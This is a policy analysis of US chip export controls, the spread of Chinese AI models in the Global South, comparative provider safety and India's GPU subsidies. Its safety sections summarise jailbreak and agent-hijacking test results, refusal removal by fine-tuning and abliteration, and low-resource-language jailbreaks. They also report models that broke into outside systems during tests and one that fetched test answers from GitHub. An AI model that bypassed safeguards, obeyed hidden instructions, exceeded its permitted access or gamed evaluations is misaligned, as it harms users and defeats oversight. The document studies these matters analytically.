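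The reporting from Kenya is about what researchers want. Njaaga (2026), in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*, describes Kenyan researchers urging African governments to build their own systems on Chinese open models. China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* quotes a Kenyan expert named Nderu, who wants to use open-weight models as "scaffolding to train our researchers". The two articles are not independent, because Njaaga relies partly on China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Neither gives the number of laboratories using Chinese models.

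| Measure | Whom it covers | Chinese models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives on Hugging Face, summer 2026 | Anyone who publishes a model | 151,448 (Qwen) | 82,506 (Google) |
| Downloads | Any person or program | 3 billion in six months (Qwen, Alibaba's figure) | 418 million in 2026 (Google) |
| Names in preprint titles and abstracts, Jin and colleagues | Researchers, compared for China and the United States | Broadly comparable rates in both countries | No separate figures for other countries |

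### Where people use DeepSeek

If the controls cause the shift, Chinese models should be most popular where the rules are strictest. The best country-level evidence is Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which estimates DeepSeek's share of AI use in the second half of 2025. Microsoft based the estimates on anonymous usage data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The estimates describe the general public and cover only DeepSeek.

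At first sight the figures fit the conjecture very well. The Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* lists the ten countries with the highest shares. Nine were under a US arms embargo at the time, and the other, Turkmenistan, is in Country Group D:1. The table adds two countries outside the top ten for comparison. Their shares can be no higher than that of Zimbabwe, which ranked ninth.

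| Country | Licence for AI chips, late 2025 | American AI services | DeepSeek's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Denial presumed | Mostly unavailable | 89% |
| Belarus | Denial presumed | Restricted | 56% |
| Cuba | Denial presumed | Restricted | 49% |
| Russia | Denial presumed | Restricted | 43% |
| Iran | Denial presumed | Restricted | About 25% |
| Syria | Denial presumed | Restricted | About 23% |
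| Turkmenistan | Licence | Limited by state censorship | Between 18% and 23% |
| Ethiopia | Denial presumed | No general US ban | 18% |
| Zimbabwe | Denial presumed | No general US ban | 17% |
| Uganda | None | No general US ban | 17% or less |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence | Available | 17% or less |

The chip rules were about equally strict for Belarus and Zimbabwe, but DeepSeek's share was more than three times as high in Belarus. The two countries differ in whether people can use American services. Microsoft links the high shares to places where US services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited. People in Belarus who cannot open a ChatGPT account have a strong reason to use DeepSeek, one that has little to do with the rules on shipping H100s there.

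The chip rules seem to add little to the push toward Chinese providers where American services are available. The Emirates had needed chip licences for two years and had the highest rate of AI use in the world, at 64% of working-age people, yet did not reach DeepSeek's top ten. Zimbabwe is harder to interpret, because Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times the level of other regions, including in countries such as Uganda that need no licence. The embargoed African countries could be on the list mostly because DeepSeek use is high across Africa.

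Microsoft gives commercial reasons for the African figures. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, and Huawei and others promoted it through partnerships and telecom services. ClickOrlando (2026), a Florida news site, adds that DeepSeek's popularity was often linked to its being the default chatbot on Chinese phones.

Iran only partly fits the pattern of people moving to Chinese services when they lose American ones. It is among the countries that American companies exclude most thoroughly, but DeepSeek's share there was only about half its share in Cuba. One plausible explanation is that Iranians use disguised connections to reach American services. Microsoft's data may also be poor for countries where it does little business. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek too, although it has no obvious reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success in Belarus.

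Researchers may behave differently from the public because they are more likely to know how to reach a blocked service and to need a model they can modify. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) keeps the same measure of people aged 15 to 64, so a later edition of the DeepSeek estimate would probably not separate researchers from the public either.

### Did usage change when the rules did?

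If the AI Diffusion Rule drove users to Chinese providers, Chinese models should have gained users in the middle-tier countries from January 2025 until the US government dropped the rule that May, and gained them more slowly after that. But DeepSeek released its R1 model a week after BIS announced the rule, so either event could explain a jump in early 2025. No public data series shows model use by country and month for that period.

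The nearest substitute is data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use one account to reach many companies' models. According to Human Progress, which quotes the broadcaster CNBC, Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. The share had passed 30% by 8 February 2026 and stayed above that level every week, reaching as much as 46%. By July it was about 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). This shift happened among companies that export controls on chips do not restrict, and mostly after the US had abandoned the Diffusion Rule.

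However, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Chinese models had 61% of the whole marketplace in late February, when their share among American companies was at most 46%. If both figures use the same base, customers outside the United States must have relied on Chinese models more than American companies did. Lower incomes or the presence of Chinese customers could explain the difference. The controls may also have contributed, but OpenRouter's totals cannot isolate their effect.

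The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June 2026 restricted a model, not computing power, so it can only show how users react to unreliable American access, though its suddenness seems to make it a cleaner test. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that developers and businesses around the world began to reassess their dependence on American technology. In *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, Kitson (2026) relays the same concern from CNBC.

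The rise in American companies' use of Chinese models, from a peak of 46% before July to about 60% in July, is consistent with that reaction. But the share had been climbing steeply for months, and the Chinese company Zhipu launched its flagship, GLM-5.2, one day after Fable 5 went offline. The shutdown also applied to everyone, including Americans, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Shen quotes an analyst who took the rally in Zhipu's shares as proof that investors saw an opening, but share prices reflect what investors expect, and they may have been responding partly to the new model.

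A better test became possible in November 2026, when BIS extended the licence requirement to five more countries. If the controls push researchers toward Chinese providers, the use of Chinese chips, clouds and models should grow faster in those countries than in similar countries without the requirement, such as Colombia and the Philippines. Ethiopia allows the reverse test because it left the embargo list in September. Both changes are too recent to have produced results.

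### Price, open weights and language

Price explains much of the shift among companies. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites an OpenRouter employee who said Chinese open-source models were 60 to 90% cheaper. At those prices, a fixed grant buys 2.5 to 10 times as many tokens. The American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expects to save millions. A university in Hanoi or Nairobi has at least as much reason to save money, whether or not export controls are in place.

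Researchers also need open weights for work that requires their own copy of a model, such as studying how it works inside, retraining it on hospital records that cannot leave the country, or keeping the same version for a three-year project. The best American models run only on their developers' servers, and the developers decide how far customers can adapt them. American companies do publish open models, including Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and the success of GPT-OSS suggests that the United States could compete, according to Interconnects. Until recently, though, Qwen offered a wider choice. Alibaba counted more than 460 open Qwen models by August 2026.

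Researchers can train open models further on languages that the leading models handle poorly. The leading models do well in widely spoken African languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, but their coverage of the continent's more than 2,000 languages is patchy. *Sunflower* (2026) describes how Sunbird dealt with this in Uganda by training two versions of Qwen 3, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on Ugandan languages. These models had the best comprehension yet measured in most of the country's languages. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, calls Qwen a practical choice for Sunbird because of its low cost and strong performance.

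Sunbird then used an American model for newer work. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) explains that Google's smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. Developers can also embed them in phones and train them on speech as well as text, which is useful where many people cannot read. Munga, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argues that African developers "are choosing what China offers" and would choose American products if those suited them better.

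Export controls can hardly explain either decision. Uganda is under no chip licence requirement, and Sunbird could download both Qwen and Gemma without asking anyone. The shortage of computing power did influence the choice, this time in favour of the American model. Sunbird has not switched completely, however. It has published both Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 versions of Sunflower, so it seems to treat the two families as interchangeable starting points. Much of the work in a project like this is collecting text and recordings in local languages, which a team can reuse with any open model.

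Sunflower is one case, and it is well known partly because it makes a neat story. But it shows that a research team can move away from a Chinese model with little difficulty. Leaving Huawei's chips would be much harder, because a laboratory would have to replace its hardware and adapt its software.

### What China offers

China's government has made access to AI part of its diplomacy. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping pledged support for open-source models and for AI as an "international public good". China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization there. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that many analysts see the organization as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. In September Xi proposed an open-source AI community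 for the BRICS countries, with technical training, according to *China’s AI push to the Global South* in CKGSB Knowledge, from a Beijing business school.

Free or subsidised computing time would help a poor laboratory most, because open weights are of little use to a researcher with no chip to run them on. Chinese announcements that commit to this, with a number of chip-hours and a way for foreign academics to apply, are hard to find. Researchers abroad have mainly received the models themselves, which cost Alibaba almost nothing more for each extra user.

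### Did Washington hand the market to China?

Critics of the Diffusion Rule predicted that it would push researchers toward Chinese providers. The newsletter From the New World argued in early 2025 that companies selling to more countries can spread the high cost of training over more customers and learn from local users. It expected American companies to lose both advantages in middle-tier countries while Chinese companies expanded freely. It compared the danger to China's earlier success in selling 5G mobile networks and warned of "surrendering the developing world's AI infrastructure to China".

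Brookings identified a less direct way the controls could have pushed African governments toward Chinese providers. The Diffusion Rule emphasised that partners should have supply chains independent of countries such as China, but many African governments already used Chinese equipment. They might therefore have failed the American conditions and been left with Chinese suppliers for future purchases.

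Defenders of the controls reply that China had few chips to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, estimated Huawei's output using assumptions it called very aggressive, including 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026. Even on those assumptions, Huawei would have made about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026, and Chinese companies would have wanted all of it. The reported plans for 600,000 to 750,000 chips in 2026 are well below the 2 million assumed, although counting methods differ because each Huawei 910C contains two pieces of silicon and can be counted as one chip or two.

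So far, the evidence on chips supports defenders of the controls. Huawei's offers in 2025 were tiny and produced no confirmed large sale. The newsletter From the New World left out the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which would have let a university in Nairobi or Jakarta import far more H100s than it could afford. Chinese companies also could not expand as freely as the newsletter assumed, because the headquarters test applies to their operations abroad.

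The scarcity argument is weaker for universities than for national markets because universities need so few chips. If Huawei made 750,000 chips in a year, one percent would be 7,500, enough to give more than 900 laboratories eight each. Huawei could supply academics across several continents without noticeably hurting its customers at home if the Chinese government decided the goodwill was worth it, but nothing suggests that the government has.

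A shortage of chips in China also does not stop the spread of open-weight models, which run on whatever hardware the user has. Qwen, for example, reached Uganda without China having to export any chips. A shortage can limit DeepSeek's hosted chatbot, however, because it runs on the company's own limited stock of chips.

The controls may still have helped Chinese models indirectly, by giving their makers a reason to publish them. Jin and colleagues argue that when a country cannot count on access to foreign chips and services, models that anyone can run and improve become more valuable to it. They note that Moonshot and Zhipu moved from mixed strategies to more open ones. If they are right, the controls would give a researcher in Nairobi more free Chinese models to choose from, even though no rule had cut off access to American ones. However, China's 2021 Five-Year Plan had made open source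 a national strategy more than a year before the first chip rule, so the controls did not start the change, though they may have hastened it.

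## Is safety worse when researchers use Chinese providers?

If the controls push some researchers toward Chinese providers, safety suffers only if those providers take less care than American ones. Care covers at least five practices, and a company can be good at one and poor at another. A company can publish a policy on which dangerous abilities would make it hold a model back. It can test a model for those abilities before release, or let outsiders do so. It can make its models refuse harmful requests and withstand jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a refusal). If it runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse and close accounts. If it rents out chips, it can check who its customers are.

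The safety practices that matter depend on what the researcher uses. A hospital laboratory in Hanoi that rents Alibaba's chips to train a tumour classifier does not use Alibaba's language models, so only the customer checks are relevant. A linguist in Nairobi who downloads Alibaba's Qwen model depends on how Alibaba trained and tested it, and no company monitors how the linguist uses it.

### Grades for nine companies

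The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies' policies and testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives the overall grade and the grades for three of the six areas.

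| Company | Home | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
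| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of the gap. Meta and xAI average just under 1. A researcher who switches from Claude to DeepSeek goes from the top of the table almost to the bottom, but one who switches from xAI's Grok to Qwen moves slightly up the table. On current harms, which include benchmark tests of how models behave, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta.

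The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities and outside review. Their scores may partly reflect limited disclosure, since the Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information and acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its questionnaire, though Z.ai did. To reduce bias, the institute gave its experts an explanation of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven experts works in Beijing. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. Its position on superintelligence gives it a reason to grade every company harshly, but no obvious reason to favour American ones. The index does not include Moonshot.

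### American and British tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models directly, so its results depend less on what companies disclose. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

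CAISI also tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American models, and in simulation some sent phishing emails or passed on login details. Hijacking is a greater risk to honest researchers than jailbreaking because it harms the laboratory running the agent.

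CAISI has an interest in the result because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the findings to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Politics may also affect what CAISI publishes. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped releasing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models and had lost two leaders within four months.

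CAISI has nevertheless published favorable results for a Chinese company's model. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI gave each model 30 malicious hacking requests, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, but it resisted tailored attacks less well than closed American models did.

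GLM-5.2 did worse on other tests. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser. These requests had no openly malicious wording, so the model's refusals seem to depend heavily on how a request is phrased.

The test set-up also favoured the American models. CAISI used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through cloud services and, for the safeguard tests, left on the separate filters that screen requests. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its hosted service. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is useful to a laboratory choosing between paying for Claude and downloading GLM, but it can't show how much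 of the difference is due to Z.ai being Chinese.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not compare Kimi K3's safeguards with those of American models. When the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, but the evaluators had switched off the American models' filters to measure those models' full ability. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

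Kimi K3 would therefore help with an attack but was less capable of it than its American rivals. That gap protects only briefly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking.

### Chinese tests and rules

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that researches and sells advice on AI safety, runs a platform that monitors 15 leading American and Chinese developers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had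 risen severalfold. Both findings concern the industry as a whole, so they are not evidence that Chinese developers are becoming safer or less safe than American ones.

DeepSeek commissioned an outside test, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no power to change or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. These terms support Concordia AI's independence, although a paid evaluator may hope for more work. The assessment appeared in November, five months after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, so DeepSeek's F does not reflect it. If the "0813" in the model's name is its release date, the assessment also came out more than three months after the release.

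Some criticism comes from institutions with little reason to embarrass Chinese companies. AI Safety in China reports that a think tank linked to the Chinese state found most of the coding models it examined lacked safeguards against cyber misuse. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invites companies to register for safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

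China's legal requirements for AI providers do little to protect foreign researchers. Its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for public services that could sway opinion, but they exempt services not offered to the public in China. Someone in Accra who runs Qwen on a university server gets whatever caution Alibaba trained into the model to satisfy Chinese regulators, but no further regulatory protection. An AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 calls for better risk monitoring, but AI Safety in China notes that it is in a chapter on general actions by the state. Seventeen companies have made voluntary safety commitments, according to China Daily.

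Chinese regulators also pursue a kind of safety that many researchers would not want. NIST's evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese models embeds party ideology and security weaknesses in foreign systems even if Beijing does nothing. The political bias matters a good deal to a historian or political scientist but hardly at all to someone classifying crop diseases.

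Nobody appears to have published a comparison of customer checks at American and Chinese clouds. China's AI Industry Alliance treats cloud providers as the main point of control over AI agents and runs security tests on them, according to AI Safety in China, but those tests cover how safely agents run, not who rents the chips. Before November 2026, American law did not require clouds to check every customer's identity, so a laboratory that moved from Amazon to Alibaba Cloud before then was not avoiding a check of that kind. Amazon does have the advantage that Washington could more easily demand its records if something went wrong.

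### A Chinese precaution and American accidents

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that outsiders could not check the company's figures until it published the weights, which it did in early November.

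The reduction was modest. The model solved 81% of the tasks, down from 90.5%, but that was still about two and a half times its predecessor's 33%. Users can train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, but they would have to teach it any knowledge it never acquired. Removing training data is therefore one of the few precautions that still work after an open release, although a skilled team could put some of the knowledge back. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages that summer, according to Concordia AI.

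American laboratories had serious accidents in the same months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Last Week in AI reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also reached the internet during an evaluation and exploited a weakness at another company. It also reports that fifteen state attorneys general accused OpenAI of failing to secure its testing environment.

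Counting such cases would be a poor way to compare countries, because a company that disclosed nothing would look safer. The Anthropic and Meta incidents are public because those companies disclosed them. The known Kimi case came to light through an outside firm, Frontier Security, which was using Kimi K3 in a defensive test. The model found a leak in its closed test environment and fetched the answers from the code-hosting site GitHub.

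### Open weights, whoever made them

Most of the Chinese models that researchers abroad use are open-weight, and many of the worries about them apply equally to American models that anyone can download. UK AISI explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to control who uses it, detect misuse, improve its safeguards or withdraw it.

| How the researcher uses the model | Who can monitor the use | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
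|---|---|---|
| Claude through Anthropic's service | Anthropic | Yes |
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | DeepSeek | Yes |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American host | The host | No, but the host can drop it |
| Qwen on the laboratory's machine | Only the laboratory | No |
| Google's Gemma on the laboratory's machine | Only the laboratory | No |

Gemma and Qwen are in the same position once a laboratory has downloaded them, while two ways of using DeepSeek differ. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, similarly argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. This is convincing for privacy and monitoring but less so for the model's own behaviour, since a model that is easy to hijack stays easy to hijack on an American server.

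Users can cheaply remove refusals from an open model through fine-tuning or through abliteration, which finds and suppresses the internal pattern that produces refusals. As Gomes recounts, Qi and colleagues (2024) broke a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten hostile examples for less than $0.20. They did this to Meta's open Llama-2 and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, to the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Closed models share this weakness wherever the company sells fine-tuning, but the company can screen the training examples or stop the service.

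GLM-5.2 is therefore at least as easy to misuse as CAISI's refusal tests indicate. The difference between 94% and 8% compliance matters little for a determined attacker who can download either model and remove its refusals. It does matter for careless users, casual mischief, and laboratories that let students or patients use a model.

Open weights also let outsiders find faults. CAISI needed no permission from Z.ai to test GLM-5.2, and Frontier Security needed none from Moonshot. UK AISI lists safety research that requires access to the weights as one benefit of open models, and this includes some of its own work on understanding models. Lawfare describes a company that responded to a cyberattack by running an open model on its own machines, which let it do in hours what would usually take days without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

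Chip controls affect this work because researchers need hardware to do it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on H200, B200 and B300 chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and storing them at 8 bits each takes 2,800 gigabytes, the memory of 35 H100s. That requires five eight-chip servers, which cost about $1.7 million at the prices Malagon and colleagues used. A university in Jakarta would need a licence to import them. Renting 40 H100s would cost at least $1,900 a day, even at the long-term price of about $2 an hour per chip, which is feasible for a short test but not for a year of study. Chip controls therefore weaken outside scrutiny of the largest Chinese models, which few universities anywhere can run.

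### Safety work that excluded researchers could do

Models are often less safe in languages that few safety teams speak. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into twelve languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded with 79% of them.

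Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) confirmed the pattern in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts and found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages, such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, as in high-resource ones. Several of the researchers worked at Alibaba's research academy, so a Chinese company's staff did some of the best-known early work on the problem.

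Both studies tested 2023 models. More recently, Singapore's AI safety institute led official partners from eight other governments, including Kenya, in testing two open-weight models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and that automated graders sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. That disagreement is the best argument for involving people who speak the languages, because a laboratory in California that relies on an automated grader for Swahili may not know when the grader is wrong.

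The chip controls may not have prevented many multilingual safety tests. Deng and colleagues' test has 3,150 prompts in total across ten languages, including English, and anyone with an account and a small budget could put them to a model. Restrictions that close accounts or forbid collaboration hurt this work most. The Singapore exercise covered Farsi without Iran's participation, presumably with the help of Farsi speakers elsewhere. An American university that wanted testers in Tehran would now probably need a specific licence.

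Repairing a weakness takes more computing power than finding one. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a team that adapts Qwen or Gemma to Luganda may accidentally make it less safe. Only that team is then in a position to notice, and it needs chips to retest and retrain the model. The controls again matter most for work on large models, since small ones fit on gaming cards.

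Wider access would plausibly produce more people who understand AI risks, but nobody seems to have measured this. The field is geographically narrow at present. Of the seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, five work in North America, one in Britain and one in Beijing. The institute acknowledges that the experts' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments.

### Does restriction only move the risk?

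In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make AI less safe. Most countries cannot train advanced models, so open weights are one of their few ways to get their own AI. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to unapproved tools, depend more on foreign clouds, or move to providers outside Western regulation. Their work then moves to places where hardly anyone can audit it.

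Whether that outcome is worse depends on two quantities. Suppose a restriction makes a share *g* of users stop, and the rest switch to a route on which each poses *m* times as much risk as before. The total risk falls only if

(1 − *g*) × *m* < 1.

If half the users stop, the restriction backfires only if the new route is more than twice as risky. If only a tenth stop, the threshold is just over 1.1 times. CAISI's DeepSeek result, 94% against 8%, would put this risk ratio, *m*, near 12 for people making malicious requests with that jailbreak. More than nine in ten of them would then have to stop for the restriction to help. GLM-5.2's refusals of hacking requests suggest a much lower *m*. Malicious users could also have chosen a permissive model from the start, and if so, the restriction changes nothing for them.

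Gomes estimates neither quantity, and the paper's evidence is indirect. A smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips shows that people evade controls, but not that researchers do. Gomes also cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey concerns workplace rules, and the 69% includes leaders who only suspected a violation. The two million models on Hugging Face show that open models are popular, but they would probably be popular without the controls too.

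The safety argument is stronger against restrictions on models than against controls on chips. A cloud company that rents out bare GPUs knows how many hours a customer uses and what it owes, but usually not what it computes, so little oversight is lost when a laboratory moves from Amazon to Huawei. A company that hosts a model can read requests and block dangerous ones. When the June 2026 order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, any user who switched to a downloaded model went from a monitored model to an unmonitored one.

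Gomes's argument also has a tension, because it seeks to protect open models, which nobody supervises once they run on a private machine. Gomes proposes building verification into the chips, but concedes that existing chips will run for years without it and that access limits can reduce real risks where capabilities are extreme. Until such chips are common, keeping open models available preserves research but does not restore oversight of it.

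## What access do existing programmes give?

Gomes warns against restricting access without offering researchers a supervised alternative. Several governments and companies already offer supervised access, either on a shared computer or through subsidised rental. India runs the best-documented scheme outside the allied countries, and most of the scheme's GPUs were idle in early 2026.

### How many GPU-hours does research take?

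A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. The academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could typically use four GPUs, which provide 672 GPU-hours a week, or about 35,000 a year, if they run continuously. Newer chips can do more computation in an hour. Measured by TPP, one H100-hour equals about eight V100-hours.

Training a national language model takes far more computing power. Malagon and colleagues' assumptions imply that their training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would use about 755,000 H100-hours. But *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) says DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for the model they took as their benchmark, 3.7 times as many. DeepSeek used H800s, which do the arithmetic of AI training as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. At the prices Malagon and colleagues use, repeating DeepSeek's run in 90 days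 would take about 1,290 chips and cost $55 million, slightly more than the $52 million they think a government could reasonably spend. Over 150 days it would cost about $33 million.

The needs of a whole community are harder to estimate. In Tsado and Lee's analysis, about 10,450 of 11,000 African data scientists had no GPU access beyond what is free. Giving each of them four H100s for ten days a year would take ten million GPU-hours, or about 1,150 H100s running continuously. Many would not use their share, but those doing serious research would want more.

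### India's subsidised GPUs

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore, a little over $1 billion. It invites companies such as Jio and Tata Communications to bid to supply GPUs, then pays part of the users' rent. Researchers, students, start-ups, small companies and government bodies may apply through the IndiaAI portal. They log in with an Indian government identity service, which in practice shuts out researchers abroad. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a critique by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, reports that researchers also need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each) or equivalent citations.

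IndiaAI requires applicants to submit a project proposal. It approves requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours automatically, and a committee decides on larger ones. Requests close on the 25th of each month and decisions come out on the 10th of the next, so applicants wait two to six weeks. Users must log in from registered internet addresses, and the scheme includes regular audits. These steps mainly test eligibility and merit, though they also leave a record of who used which resources.

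India's Press Information Bureau reported in early 2026 that the IndiaAI Mission offered more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour, or about 70 US cents. That price fits a 40% subsidy on the average lowest bid, which Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts at nearly ₹115. H100s cost about ₹140 an hour before the subsidy. Developers of large general-purpose models, known as foundation models, get a 100% subsidy, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

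By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average is about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, enough to run four GPUs for more than a year. That is generous, but there are few projects. If 38,000 GPUs ran continuously, they would supply all 9.3 million hours in about ten days.

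Other counts also show low use. The Takshashila Institution found just over 300 users in February 2026, with 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use. The portal's counter showed 197 end users in mid-2026. In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

If 15,114 GPUs had been busy all the time, they would have used up the 9.3 million sanctioned hours in 26 days, so the figures do not fully match. Takshashila Institution may have counted reserved chips as chips in use, or the 9.3 million hours may leave out foundation model developers. Payments are better evidence of delivery. Outlook Business reports that the mission had paid out about ₹111.85 crore (roughly $12 million) in subsidies by the time it had allocated 34,000 GPUs. The subsidy per hour ranges from ₹46 (40% of the average bid) to ₹140 (the full price of an H100), so the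 money would have paid for 8 to 24 million GPU-hours.

Academics received a small part of this. Of the first 190 approved projects, 27 belonged to researchers or academia and 78 to government bodies, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*. If academics' share of the hours matched their share of the projects, they would have about 1.3 million GPU-hours, less than half of what DeepSeek used for one training run.

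The Takshashila Institution suspects that bureaucracy keeps users away. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports practical complaints, including a seven-day limit on each lease and past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a public supercomputer for AI. The 18-day training run that Khandelwal and colleagues describe would take three consecutive leases. Cost may also deter users, since 5,000 GPU-hours at ₹65 an hour cost about $3,500, a lot for a doctoral student.

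The government has changed the terms in response. It will buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs, up to 438 million GPU-hours, and pass it on to applicants. It also plans to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity worldwide at commercial rates. A researcher in Nairobi could then rent the same machines, but without the subsidy.

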